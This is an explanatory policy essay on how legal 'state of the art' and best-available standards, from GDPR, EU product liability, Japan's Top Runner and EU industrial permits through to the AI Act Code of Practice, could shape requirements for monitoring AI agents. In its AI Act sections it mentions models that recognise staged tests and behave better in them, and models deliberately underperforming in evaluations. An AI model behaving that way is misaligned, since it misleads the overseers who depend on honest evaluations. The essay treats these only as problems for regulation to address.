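The state of the art has a smaller role in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under *Article 32 Security of processing*, organisations that handle personal data must choose security measures "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purpose of their data use, and how likely and severe the harm to people could be. The article lists encryption as one possible measure. According to a recital of the regulation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *article 32*, organisations weigh the state of the art and the cost in relation to the risks and the kind of data.

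A hospital that holds patient records and a bakery that holds email addresses for a newsletter can buy the same security products and services. Good encryption is cheap, so both should probably use it. The bakery can reasonably argue that the cost of a team to watch its network day and night is out of proportion to the harm a leak would cause, but the hospital would have much more trouble making that argument.

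Article 32 therefore imposes a risk-based duty that takes the state of the art into account, but the best method on the market does not determine what an organisation must do. The EU's AI code and the US air-toxics floor are both much stricter on this point.

For AI oversight, a clause modelled on Article 32 would protect small developers from paying for monitoring that their systems do not need. But it would also let a large developer argue for less monitoring. A company that left most of its agents' actions unmonitored could say that full coverage was too expensive for the risk. A regulator would then have to estimate that risk, which a best-available standard is meant to avoid.

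### What a manufacturer could have discovered

In product liability, the state of knowledge can be a defence. Under EU law, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product, and they do not have to prove that it was careless. But the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect. This development-risk defence is in Article 11(1)(e) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985.

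The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December". The old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed the date, but the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), still gives the original one.

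The directive now counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news notice, a recital adds that the law should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so following the industry's usual practice is not enough to establish it. Suppose every developer runs the same ten safety tests before releasing a model, and a published paper describes an eleventh test that would have revealed the defect. A developer that ran only the usual ten has not proved that the defect was undiscoverable. The directive does not define how widely available the knowledge must be, so a court might have to decide whether a test counts if one rival has developed it and kept it secret.

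The relevant date also moves for products that a manufacturer can update. The exemption refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and control includes the ability to supply software updates. The more sensible reading is that the manufacturer must show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as it kept control. A manufacturer might claim that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but the words about control would then add little. On the stricter reading, an AI developer that can still update a model cannot rely only on what researchers knew at its release.

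Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one is already on the market or appears later. A developer therefore does not become liable merely because a competitor has released a safer model. But because the rule is limited to a "sole reason", an injured person can still use the safer model as evidence, for example to show that the defect was discoverable.

European Union countries may also remove the defence by keeping existing rules that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects. They can introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of products if the rules are proportionate and justified by the public interest. A government that met these conditions could make the developers of certain AI systems pay for defects nobody could have found. This would give developers a reason to look for dangers beyond the current state of knowledge,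 though it might also discourage some useful products.

If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. The order could reveal what the company knew, including internal test results that a regulator working from public documents would never see. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

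But these cases will cover only some of the harm that poor oversight can cause. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, so a company could not claim for servers damaged by an AI agent.

### Tugs without radios

Courts had to decide how much weight to give an industry's usual practice long before software existed. The best-known American case on this question arose from a storm in March 1928. Two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow.

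The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast forecasts at ten that morning and ten that evening, the second about two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater. The morning forecast mentioned increasing winds, and four other tows put in at the breakwater. The evening forecast was worse, predicting "fresh to strong" winds. The crews of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither. The only radio receivers on board were the masters' own, and they did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in if he had received a report like the evening one.

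The tugs' owner could point out that only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radio receivers, while the others relied on their crews. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, did not accept this as an excuse. A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug with heavy barges strung out over half a mile had no other way to learn of some dangers. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

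Hand noted that there was no common practice to overrule, because some tugs had radios and others did not. He could therefore decide the case on the narrower ground that those who thought a receiver necessary were right and the others had been too slack. This is close to a best-available standard, since the practice of a single leading line helped show what the others should have done. But Hand still asked whether the device was cheap, reliable and useful, so a leader's expensive or unproven method would not have bound the rest.

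His broader statement goes further than a best-available standard. If some precautions are so important that even universal neglect is no excuse, a court can find every company in an industry careless, including the leaders. This partly answers the objection that the best available practice in AI may still be poor. The statement has remained influential, and an Ohio appeals court quoted the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) in a train derailment case in 1999.

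The case is limited evidence about radios because the barges were also unfit for the voyage. One leaked and its steam pump failed, and on the other, coal blocked the pump's suction. The court upheld a ruling that each tug was liable for half the damages for the loss of its barge. The opinion is also slightly unfair to the owner about price. Hand wrote in 1932 that a receiver "can now be got at small cost", but the owner had made its choice by 1928, and the opinion does not give the 1928 price.

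### Certainty or adaptability

The main objection to open clauses is that a company must guess what a court will later require. In the tug case, the owner did not learn until four years after the barges sank that its tugs should have had radios. Faced with this uncertainty, a cautious company may spend too much, while a bold one may do little and hope that nothing goes wrong.

German experience suggests that the objection is serious. Kalkar's operator received its first permit in 1972, but the dispute over the legal basis lasted until a ruling in August 1978. Three years later, Benda said that administrative courts had issued numerous and partly conflicting decisions on nuclear safety. The boundary between required precautions and acceptable residual risk was still extremely controversial. The wording of the clauses can also confuse engineers, because German legislation uses about forty different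 formulas, according to DVGW.

There is also evidence for the usual reply that fixed rules go out of date. In 1928 a US statute on ships' radios required a transmitter for calling for help but not a receiver for weather forecasts. An owner could have obeyed that clear rule and still lost both barges. An AI law that prescribed a particular monitor in 2023 would probably have aged just as badly.

A duty to follow accepted practice does not guarantee certainty either. In *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen*, Halstenberg (2025) argues that German building law should drop the phrase "generally accepted rules of technology". He writes that legal requirements already lead builders to follow the state of the art to a large extent, and that courts often treat current technical rulebooks as accepted rules even though the phrase refers to methods proven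 by experience. If he is right, a builder who relies on long-established methods may have less legal protection than the wording suggests.

Fixed rules do seem worse for a field that changes as fast as AI, but the uncertainty an open clause creates depends on when somebody applies it. A reactor operator learns whether regulators accept its plans before it builds, although a neighbour can still challenge the permit. The tug owner had nobody to ask beforehand. Like the reactor operator, an AI developer could submit its oversight plan to a regulator before training or deploying a model. Approval could protect the developer from penalties, but that protection would have to expire soon because leading practice changes quickly.

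Lawmakers can also combine an open clause with fixed minimum rules. Drafters do this with technical norms in all four legal systems that the BAFU opinion examines. The norms often set a minimum while they are in force, so the authorities only have to find out what has changed since experts wrote them. As Benda described it, German radiation law in 1981 combined numerical dose limits with a general duty to minimise radiation, so staying within the limits did not entitle an operator to ignore better protection.

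For AI, the law might require at least that a monitor check every action an agent takes with a tool, and add an open-ended duty to adopt better methods as they appear. A company would then know that checking only a sample of actions was unlawful, even if it remained unsure how good its monitor had to be. Someone would still have to write these minimum rules and keep them current. Many of the people best able to do so are employed by the few companies that would have to follow the rules, so a regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to check their proposals.

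## Standards that rise as leaders improve: Japan's Top Runner programme and EU industrial permits

In Japan's Top Runner programme and the EU's permit system for industrial plants, officials survey leading performers at intervals, publish new numbers, and give everyone else several years to reach them. The published numbers spare companies much of the guessing about what a court will demand under an open clause. Repeated surveys also let the standard rise as leaders improve, whereas the US air-toxics floor may never move after EPA first computes it.

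### The best product on sale becomes the target

Japan has had efficiency standards for refrigerators, air conditioners and cars since its Energy Conservation Law of 1979. Officials at first relied heavily on what manufacturers told them about possible improvements. This left too much to the manufacturers' discretion, according to *Top Runner Program* (2015), a brochure from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). By the 1990s, regulators worried that new models no longer used less energy than the ones they replaced, according to Nordqvist's *The Top Runner policy concept* (2007). Japan revised the law in 1998, and Top Runner began in April 1999 with 11 product groups. By 2015 it covered 31, including window frames and insulation.

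A working group that includes academics, manufacturers and consumer organisations develops each target. With the industry's help, it measures the efficiency of every product of that kind on the Japanese market and identifies the most efficient, the "top runner". It then estimates how much the technology will improve by a target year, three to ten years ahead, and adds that to the top runner's efficiency. For small room air conditioners, the 2010 target was 3 to 4% above the best models of 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's policy summary *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

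METI argues that starting from a real product saves time. Before a law can ban every product below some minimum efficiency, officials must show carefully that the minimum makes economic sense, which can take years of negotiation. A Top Runner target usually takes about a year and a half from proposal to law. It can take up to two and a half years, especially where nobody has yet agreed how to measure efficiency, according to *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* (Siderius and Nakagami, 2012), which compares the Japanese programme with the EU's efficiency rules for products.

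METI does not normally set targets for equipment it has no established way to measure. AI oversight might not meet that condition today, since both coverage figures and simulated attacks can mislead. A legislature that wanted a Top Runner programme for AI would first have to pay to develop a good test.

Efficiency also depends on size, so METI sometimes uses a formula instead of a single number. A 21-inch television needs more power than a 15-inch one, and if the best 15-inch set determined the limit for both, manufacturers would find it almost impossible to make the larger ones. The permitted consumption therefore rises with screen size.

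METI set fuel-economy targets for cars by weight class. A petrol car weighing 1,260 kilograms had to reach 16.0 kilometres per litre by 2010, but one weighing 1,270 kilograms had to reach only 13.0. Ten extra kilograms lowered the target by almost a fifth, which gave manufacturers a reason to make cars just under the boundary heavier. The targets for 2015 used narrower classes, and all but one of the steps between classes changed the target by less than a tenth. An AI law that set easier duties for less capable models would give developers a similar reason to keep a model just below a threshold.

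### Averages across a manufacturer's sales

METI does not require every product to meet the target. It takes each manufacturer's domestic sales in a category and calculates an average weighted by the number of units:

average = sum of (units shipped × efficiency of each unit) ÷ total units shipped

Suppose the target for a refrigerator is 400 kilowatt-hours a year. A company ships 60,000 refrigerators that use 350 and 40,000 that use 460. Its average is 394, so it complies, although two-fifths of its refrigerators miss the target.

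For measures such as kilometres per litre, the correct average is a harmonic mean, which reflects the fuel that the cars use. If one car travels 10 kilometres on a litre and another travels 30, driving each 100 kilometres takes 13.3 litres in total. Their average is therefore 15 kilometres per litre, compared with an arithmetic mean of 20. METI applies a weighted harmonic mean to air conditioners too.

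Averaging lets a company keep selling an inefficient model that customers want if it sells enough efficient ones to compensate. The company therefore has a reason to promote its best products and to exceed the target with some of them. Siderius and Nakagami add that averaging helps companies that update their models at different times, as electronics manufacturers do.

Averaging works for energy because savings add up across products. The harm from poor AI oversight doesn't average out. A developer that monitored all its routine traffic and none of its most dangerous agents could have an excellent average. An AI benchmark would be safer with a separate minimum for each kind of high-risk work. Siderius and Nakagami recommend replacing the average with a true minimum for appliances too, because it would make enforcement simpler and more transparent.

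METI checks compliance by sending manufacturers questionnaires after the target year. If a company falls far short, the minister can issue a recommendation, then make it public, then order the company to follow it. According to *Top Runner Program*, these measures apply only to manufacturers large enough to affect national energy use and financially strong enough to improve. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* gives the threshold for cars and refrigerators as 2,000 units a year when the programme began. Siderius and Nakagami write that the threat of public embarrassment works well with Japanese companies but may work less well with foreign or little-known ones.

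### Products that do not count

METI does not always base the target on the most efficient product on the market. It leaves out what it calls specialty goods, including equipment made to order in small numbers, products that a company probably sells below cost to improve its image, and products whose safety and reliability are still unproven. It also leaves out rare technologies with an uncertain future, because a target based on them could force products with ordinary technology off the market. It also excludes categories with only one or two models, whose high efficiency may come at the expense of functions that buyers want.

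Siderius and Nakagami describe two further limits. A very expensive product does not set the standard if its lower running costs would never repay its price, even after mass production has made it cheaper. A unique product that depends on patented technology should not set the standard either, because the technology's owner could then control whether rivals were able to comply.

Excluded products can still raise the target, because the working group considers their technology when it estimates future progress. This is a sensible compromise because the group can learn from a promising prototype without requiring every manufacturer to copy it.

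Several of these exclusions would suit AI oversight. A regulator should probably ignore a monitor that a developer runs on one showcase project at enormous expense, or one that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. The exclusion for rare technologies would be riskier to copy. In a field with a handful of leading companies, a new method usually starts at one of them, so excluding rare methods could remove the practices the law is meant to spread. A regulator could instead ask whether other developers can obtain or reproduce the method.

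### Targets that manufacturers passed easily

The first targets for air conditioners and refrigerators fell due in 2004. Siderius and Nakagami compare the average gains that officials expected with those that manufacturers achieved. They also report how many models already met the 2004 target in 2000:

| Product | Expected gain | Achieved gain | Models that met the target in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
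| Air conditioners | 63% | 67.8% | 40% |
| Refrigerators | 30.5% | 55.2% | 47% |

The gains for air conditioners are for small wall-mounted models. The Japanese energy-conservation centre AEEC (2006) puts the expected gain for these at 66.1%, which would mean manufacturers only just exceeded it.

The air conditioner percentage measures the rise in efficiency, while the refrigerator percentage measures the fall in electricity use. Air conditioners went from moving 3.01 units of heat per unit of electricity to 5.05, so they needed about 40% less electricity for the same work. Refrigerators therefore improved more, despite the lower percentage. By 2004 the average new refrigerator used about a third less electricity than officials had expected.

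METI presents such results as a success that exceeded expectations. Siderius and Nakagami suggest that the targets were not strict enough. Almost half of the refrigerator models met their target four years early, which supports this explanation. Petrol cars show the same pattern. AEEC reports that they had improved by 22.0% by 2004, whereas officials had expected 23.0% by 2010.

Siderius and Nakagami cite an earlier evaluation by Tojo that offers a partial defence of the Japanese standards. Tojo concluded that manufacturers needed to be at least as well equipped technically as their foreign counterparts to meet them. But this only compares Japan with other countries, and standards might have been too low in all of them.

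*Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines*, an evaluation from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, says that the best product on sale may not be a suitable guide to what is technically and economically feasible, and that policymakers have limited discretion to adjust the standard. If every manufacturer has been slow to improve, the best product will be mediocre, and the target based on it will be too.

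It is also hard to say how much of the improvement Top Runner caused, because nobody knows how efficient products would have become without it. This makes estimates of the total energy saved unreliable. A law on green procurement encouraged manufacturers to apply better technology before the target years too. Still, the worry that efficiency had stalled in the 1990s gives some reason to think Top Runner made a difference.

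The refrigerator case shows the risk of relying on forecasts to set AI standards. In a field that improves quickly, today's best method can become ordinary before a target based on it takes effect. Japanese officials can start a revision early if manufacturers meet a target well before its deadline. An AI law could make this automatic, for example by requiring a review once half of the developers meet the next target.

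### What "best available techniques" means in EU law

The EU regulates large industrial plants through individual permits that limit each plant's emissions. *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), known as the Industrial Emissions Directive, requires authorities to base those limits on the "best available techniques" (BAT) and defines each word of that term.

"Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate. This requires weighing different kinds of harm against each other, whereas EPA ranks plants separately for each pollutant. A device that cleans the air by creating toxic wastewater might put a plant at the top of EPA's ranking for the air pollutant and still fail the European test.

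A technique is "available" if an industry can use it at the necessary scale under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. It does not have to be used in the EU, as long as a plant's operator can reasonably obtain it. A method used at only one plant, in Korea, could therefore qualify. But cost matters from the start, unlike in the calculation of the US floor.

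"Techniques" covers both the technology and the way people design, build, maintain, operate and close a plant. An equally broad definition would be useful for AI oversight, because one limited to technology would miss failures by the people who review a monitor's warnings.

The directive treats "emerging techniques" separately. These are new methods that could, if commercially developed, protect people and the environment better than existing ones, or equally well at lower cost.

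The definition allows several techniques to count as "best" without ranking them. The EEB (2024), a network of environmental groups, has proposed that the EU's technical documents list techniques in order of effectiveness, with those that prevent pollution ahead of those that only reduce it.

### How the EU sets limits for ceramics plants

The EU works out what BAT requires by drawing up reference documents, a procedure officials call the Sevilla process. Most cover one industry, while others cover subjects that arise in many industries, such as cooling systems or energy efficiency, according to the European Commission's *BAT reference documents*. The recent document on ceramics is a convenient example because US courts also dealt with limits for ceramics kilns.

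The Commission first organises an exchange of information among EU countries, the industry, environmental and health groups, and the European Chemicals Agency. The participants share data on plants' short- and long-term emissions, raw materials, energy use and waste. They also discuss what each technique costs and whether it moves pollution from one place to another. The final numbers have to reflect what plants achieve with the best available techniques, so the exchange needs data from plants that perform well. The directive does not specify what percentage of plants the standard must be based on.

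A technical working group then examines the evidence and drafts the conclusions. More than 130 experts attended the final meeting on ceramics from 2 to 6 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *BREF News* (2026). They finalised the first set of conclusions under the revised directive.

The group's text is not yet binding. A forum of EU countries, industry and environmental groups has six months after the final meeting to give an opinion, which the Commission must publish. A committee of national representatives then considers the conclusions before the Commission adopts them as a formal decision.

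Once the Commission publishes that decision, national authorities have four years to update the permits of existing plants and make sure the plants comply. If the Commission published it in December 2026, for example, existing kilns would have until December 2030 to comply.

The conclusions usually give a range of emission levels. Suppose the range for a pollutant is 5 to 20 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. With the best available techniques, one kiln can reach 8, a second that fires dirtier clay can reach 15, and a third can reach only 24. The permits for the first two may differ, but neither can allow more than 20 under normal operation. The third kiln's owner has to improve it or seek an exception. As in the United States, each owner chooses how to comply.

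The European method deals with the dirty-clay problem more easily than the US formula does, because a range can allow for differences between plants without a separate category for each kind of clay. The disadvantage is that each authority has to decide where in the range a plant belongs, and the plant's owner knows far more about that than the authority does.

If pollution around a plant would exceed an EU quality standard even if its emissions are within the range, the authority must add stricter conditions to the permit. A local authority may also choose to go beyond BAT. An AI law would need similar safeguards for the most dangerous systems.

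### The strict end of the range

Before the 2024 revision, national authorities tended to set limits at the lax end of the range. In the example, the first two kilns would both have received a limit of 20, although one could reach 8 and the other 15. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which contains the revision, criticises this practice because it "discourages frontrunners from implementing more effective techniques". A company that spent money to go below the lax limit could be competing with others that had spent nothing.

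Authorities must now set the strictest limit that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The operator must assess whether its plant can meet the strict end of the range, and must show the best overall performance the plant can achieve. In the example, the first kiln would receive a limit of about 8 and the second about 15.

This stops authorities from simply giving every plant the laxest limit, but it makes the limit depend heavily on the operator's own assessment. An operator who admits that a kiln can reach 8 has to meet 8, so operators may understate what their plants can do. The authority therefore needs enough expertise to challenge the assessment. An AI regulator would need similar expertise to challenge a developer that claimed it could not monitor more of its agents without crippling its research.

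The change will also take time. EU countries had until 1 July 2026 to put the revision into national law. For a plant that the directive already covered, the new rule generally applies when the authority updates its permit after new conclusions for its industry, and by 1 September 2036 at the latest. Some plants could therefore keep their old limits until then.

The revision also strengthened penalties. For the most serious violations, national law must allow fines of at least 3% of a company's annual turnover in the EU. But the European Commission has already proposed easing some of the revision's other duties. It wants to let a company prepare one environmental management plan for all its plants in a country instead of one for each plant.

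### Exceptions for individual plants

The third kiln in the example cannot get below 24. The permitting authority may let it exceed the range only if compliance would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The imbalance must be due to the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so a company's lack of money is not a ground for an exception.

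The authority must publish its reasons, reassess the exception at least every four years, and make sure that the plant causes no significant pollution. The Commission must set a standard method for comparing costs with benefits, which should make it harder for a local authority that favours the operator to approve a weak case for an exception.

In a crisis, such as a severe energy shortage, authorities can relax limits for three months and extend this once by up to three more. They must notify the Commission, which has two months to object. An AI law might need a similar provision for an outage that disables a developer's monitors, though for dangerous agents it would usually be safer to stop their work until the monitors are running again.

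Other exceptions help companies that try something new. An authority may suspend the usual requirements for up to 30 months while a company tests an emerging technique at its plant. If the company commits to the lower emissions that emerging techniques can achieve, it may have six years to comply instead of four. The period can be up to eight years for a major rebuilding that greatly reduces greenhouse gas emissions.

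### Keeping business secrets

A company may hesitate to describe its best methods to a group that includes its competitors. Under the revised directive, confidential information goes to the Commission and to officials of EU countries and agencies who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Other participants receive data that does not identify a company or plant.

As an exception, representatives of environmental groups and industry associations may see identifiable information if anonymous data would make the exchange ineffective and they sign an agreement. But a recital in the 2024 revision calls for rules to stop participants sharing confidential information with any trade association that has an economic interest in the industry. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and an industry association is an obvious way for one company's secrets to reach another.

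Anonymising data would protect AI developers much less than it protects owners of ceramics kilns. There are so few leading AI companies that a description of detectors that run on every token would probably identify OpenAI even without naming it. An AI regulator would do better to keep the details confidential and publish only the performance level others must reach.

### Speed, data and recent investment

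The two systems follow roughly this timetable:

| | Top Runner | EU permits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | About 1.5 years, sometimes up to 2.5 | Up to 4 years of information exchange, then an opinion and formal adoption |
| Time to comply | 3 to 10 years | Usually up to 4 years, with longer periods for some new techniques |
| Next revision | As the target year approaches, or earlier if manufacturers meet the target | An aim of every 8 years |

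If a leading company demonstrated a better method in January 2027 and officials started work at once, a Top Runner target based on it could apply from mid-2031 at the earliest. If the European exchange took its full four years, existing plants might not have to comply until 2035 or later. Even so, the EU issues new conclusions after each review, while EPA does not have to recalculate the US floor in its eight-year review.

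These delays seem to be common in systems of this kind. Siderius and Nakagami found that setting or revising a standard took five to six years on average, both in Top Runner and in the EU's separate programme for product design. The EU has even been slow to update its procedures. The Commission had until 1 July 2026 to amend its 2012 guidance on collecting data and drafting reference documents, but the committee of national representatives approved a draft only on 13 July, according to the European Commission's *BREF News* (2026). The amendment was still a draft in early October, according to Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law.

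Either timetable would be far too slow for AI oversight, which changed noticeably at both Anthropic and OpenAI within one summer. But much of the delay comes from redesigning products or rebuilding factories. Developers can change monitoring software much faster, although they may also need more computing power and trained reviewers, so an AI law could give them months instead of years. The regulator would also have to work faster, perhaps by collecting results continuously instead of starting a new survey for each revision.

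Access to data would be a bigger problem. Anyone can buy a refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses, so METI depends on manufacturers mainly for sales figures. A plant's emissions are harder for outsiders to measure, but EU permits require operators to report their monitoring results at least once a year, and authorities must publish the results they hold. AI oversight is even harder to observe, because outsiders cannot buy a developer's internal monitor and test it. The EU's system of permits and regular reports is therefore a better model than Japan's market survey.

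Top Runner puts fairly little pressure on a company that has just invested. The manufacturer of the best product already has a model at or near the next target. Its competitors have to catch up, but they have at least three years to recover the cost of their current designs. US law instead protects some recent leaders by leaving them out of the floor calculation.

The EU directive gives less protection to a company that has bought ordinary equipment. A kiln owner who installs a new filter a year before the Commission publishes stricter conclusions must still comply within four years of publication. The directive has no general exception for recent purchases, though the owner might argue that the plant's technical characteristics make a second upgrade disproportionately expensive. Companies that attempt more ambitious changes can get six or eight years.

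This arrangement is attractive for AI because it rewards developers for trying a better method instead of buying whatever meets the current standard. But the directive still requires authorities to prevent significant pollution while a plant undergoes a long rebuild. A developer given extra time to build a better monitor should likewise have to keep an adequate one running, or keep its most dangerous agents switched off until the new monitor works.

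## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU already requires developers of the most capable AI models to keep up with the best methods for assessing danger. Its AI Act sets broad duties, which have applied since 2025. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July of that year, that explains how a company can fulfil them. The code requires the "state of the art" at several points. Its drafters defined the phrase but did not specify who decides which methods qualify. This avoids the slow surveys that Japanese targets and EU industrial permits rely on, but it creates some uncertainty.

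### Article 55 and the code

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is the company that puts a model on the market, and systemic risk is the danger that a very capable model will cause large-scale harm, such as a major cyberattack or a loss of human control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models for systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect their models against digital and physical attacks.

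The leading developers help determine which companies have these duties. Systemic risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model that stays the same while its rivals improve should therefore eventually stop meeting the definition. But the computing threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk does not adjust automatically.

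The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU countries, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means.

However, signing the code does not guarantee that a company has obeyed the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could in principle carry out every measure in the safety chapter and still break the law.

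CSET writes that this chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". If so, how far it exceeds what leading companies already did depends on how the AI Office interprets three terms in the glossary.

### "Best practice", "state of the art" and "appropriate"

Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it may rely on best practice, the state of the art, or something newer than either.

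Suppose most providers agree that the best way to learn whether a model would sabotage its developer's software is to give it 200 staged coding tasks. That test is best practice, even if some providers run only 50 tasks to save money. A university group then finds that models often recognise staged tasks and behave better in them, so it uses real projects to build tasks that are harder to recognise. If other researchers confirm the finding, the new tasks could be state of the art before any provider has used them.

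"State of the art" means something different in German law, where it is the middle of three levels. The code's "best practice" is closer to the lowest German level, "generally accepted rules", and the code's "state of the art", which includes research, is closer to the highest.

The definition of best practice does not specify how many providers must accept a method, and it refers to acceptance rather than use. It covers all providers of models with systemic risk, so the views of a company that never signed the code can help determine what best practice is. It also allows the standard to fall if providers come to agree that a cheaper method is good enough.

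### Where each level applies

Samwald and colleagues do not demand the state of the art everywhere:

| Part of the provider's work | Level in the code |
|---|---|
| The overall safety framework, in which the company describes how it manages risk | State of the art |
| Model evaluations, and the techniques used to bring out a model's full abilities | At least state of the art |
| Modelling and estimating risks | At least state of the art |
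| Tests of whether safety measures work | At least state of the art |
| The safety measures themselves, such as monitoring a model's outputs | Appropriate |
| Monitoring a model after it goes on the market | Appropriate |

The strictest level therefore applies mainly to measuring danger. Most oversight methods that a benchmark might cover, including monitors that check an agent's actions, are safety measures and only have to be appropriate. A provider could use a best-practice monitor as long as the provider tested it with state-of-the-art techniques, including deliberate attacks.

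The code's recital on the state of the art narrows this gap because it also covers appropriate measures. Its requirement applies only "often", so a provider could argue that its case is different, and it exempts risks that a less advanced method can conclusively rule out. But a provider that relies on an ordinary monitor for a dangerous model would have trouble satisfying the recital, because no monitor on the market today conclusively rules out a loss of control.

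The exception makes most sense for evaluations. If a small model cannot answer basic virology questions, its developer can probably rule out that the model would seriously help someone build a biological weapon, without paying for a study in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. A weak test proves much less about a strong model, because a low score may only mean that the test did not bring out what the model can do.

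The code addresses this problem through its rules on elicitation, the technical work of drawing out a model's full abilities. Providers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the chance of underestimating a model or of the model deliberately performing badly. They must also at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Because that minimum depends on the skills of likely misusers, it would still apply if every provider's testing were poor.

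Samwald and colleagues exempt a provider from the code's duty to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but the duty covers fewer models whenever a developer publishes a stronger open model.

Providers must also keep a record of why they chose to rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative. They must show this record to the AI Office on request, but they do not have to publish it.

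### Models marketed before the code

A provider can avoid some of the work by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one, which the code calls a "safe reference model". An older model can qualify either because its provider completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, or because it was on the market before the safety chapter was published.

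The older models do not need to have been assessed under the code. But the provider must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The code assumes that a provider knows a model well if it developed the model itself.

The new model must then pass a comparison for each risk. Its score on every benchmark must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or a small gain that adds no material risk. Suppose a developer's reference model, from May 2025, scores 40, 55 and 30 on three benchmarks for dangerous skills. A new model that scores 38, 55 and 30 can qualify as "similarly safe or safer". One that scores 20, 50 and 35 normally cannot, because its third score is higher, even though its average is lower. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer must not know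 of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

A model that passes for a given risk does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. If it passes for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to update its report every six months.

This rule is defensible because people had used the older models widely, and a new one with the same abilities seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe that they did not. Repeating every expensive test would also take staff away from more capable systems. But a record without disasters is much weaker evidence than an assessment, especially for harms that are rare or hard to trace. The Act's timetable is another reason for caution. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules for new models from 2026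 but for existing models only from 2027.

The rule may also allow the reference model to change gradually. A new model with slightly higher scores can count as similarly safe if the increase adds no material risk. Once the provider has completed its assessment of the new model and reported it to the AI Office, it may become a reference for the next one. The code does not clearly require a comparison with the original model, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

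Frontier models have improved so much that few new ones are likely to score as low as a model from early 2025. The pre-code route will therefore mostly help companies that build smaller models. A drafter who copied the rule could reduce its weaknesses by setting an expiry date for old reference models and measuring every successor against the first model in the chain.

### When a rival has a better test

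Suppose two signatories, A and B, each use the same 50 simulated attacks to test a model's ability to break into computer networks. Signatory A trains a version of its model not to refuse, gives it suitable tools and lets it try each attack 20 times. Signatory B asks the version it plans to sell to try each attack once.

The number of attempts alone can change the result dramatically. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 is

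1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A would therefore expect its model to complete about 32 of the 50 attacks at least once. With an equally capable model, B would expect two or three. B might conclude that its model is safe when it has only used a weaker test.

The AI Office should be able to see the difference. B must normally send the office a report with all evaluation results relevant to the risk by the time it puts its model on the market. The report must explain how B ran and scored the tests and how it brought out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A must provide the same information about its own model.

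Under the code, the AI Office can then ask B for many more samples, a detailed description of its evaluations, and its reasons for choosing this method. B could claim that its weaker test conclusively ruled out the risk, but a single attempt at each attack would not support that. It could also argue that its model is similarly safe to a reference model. Or it could try to show that its cheaper method leads to equal or better safety, which would count as an advance on the state of the art under the code.

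B's most promising answer is that A's method is not the state of the art, perhaps because only A uses it and no independent researcher has checked it. The code has no procedure for settling this dispute. Samwald and colleagues do not treat the strongest provider's method as binding on the others, so the AI Office would have to show why A's test is at the forefront and B's is not.

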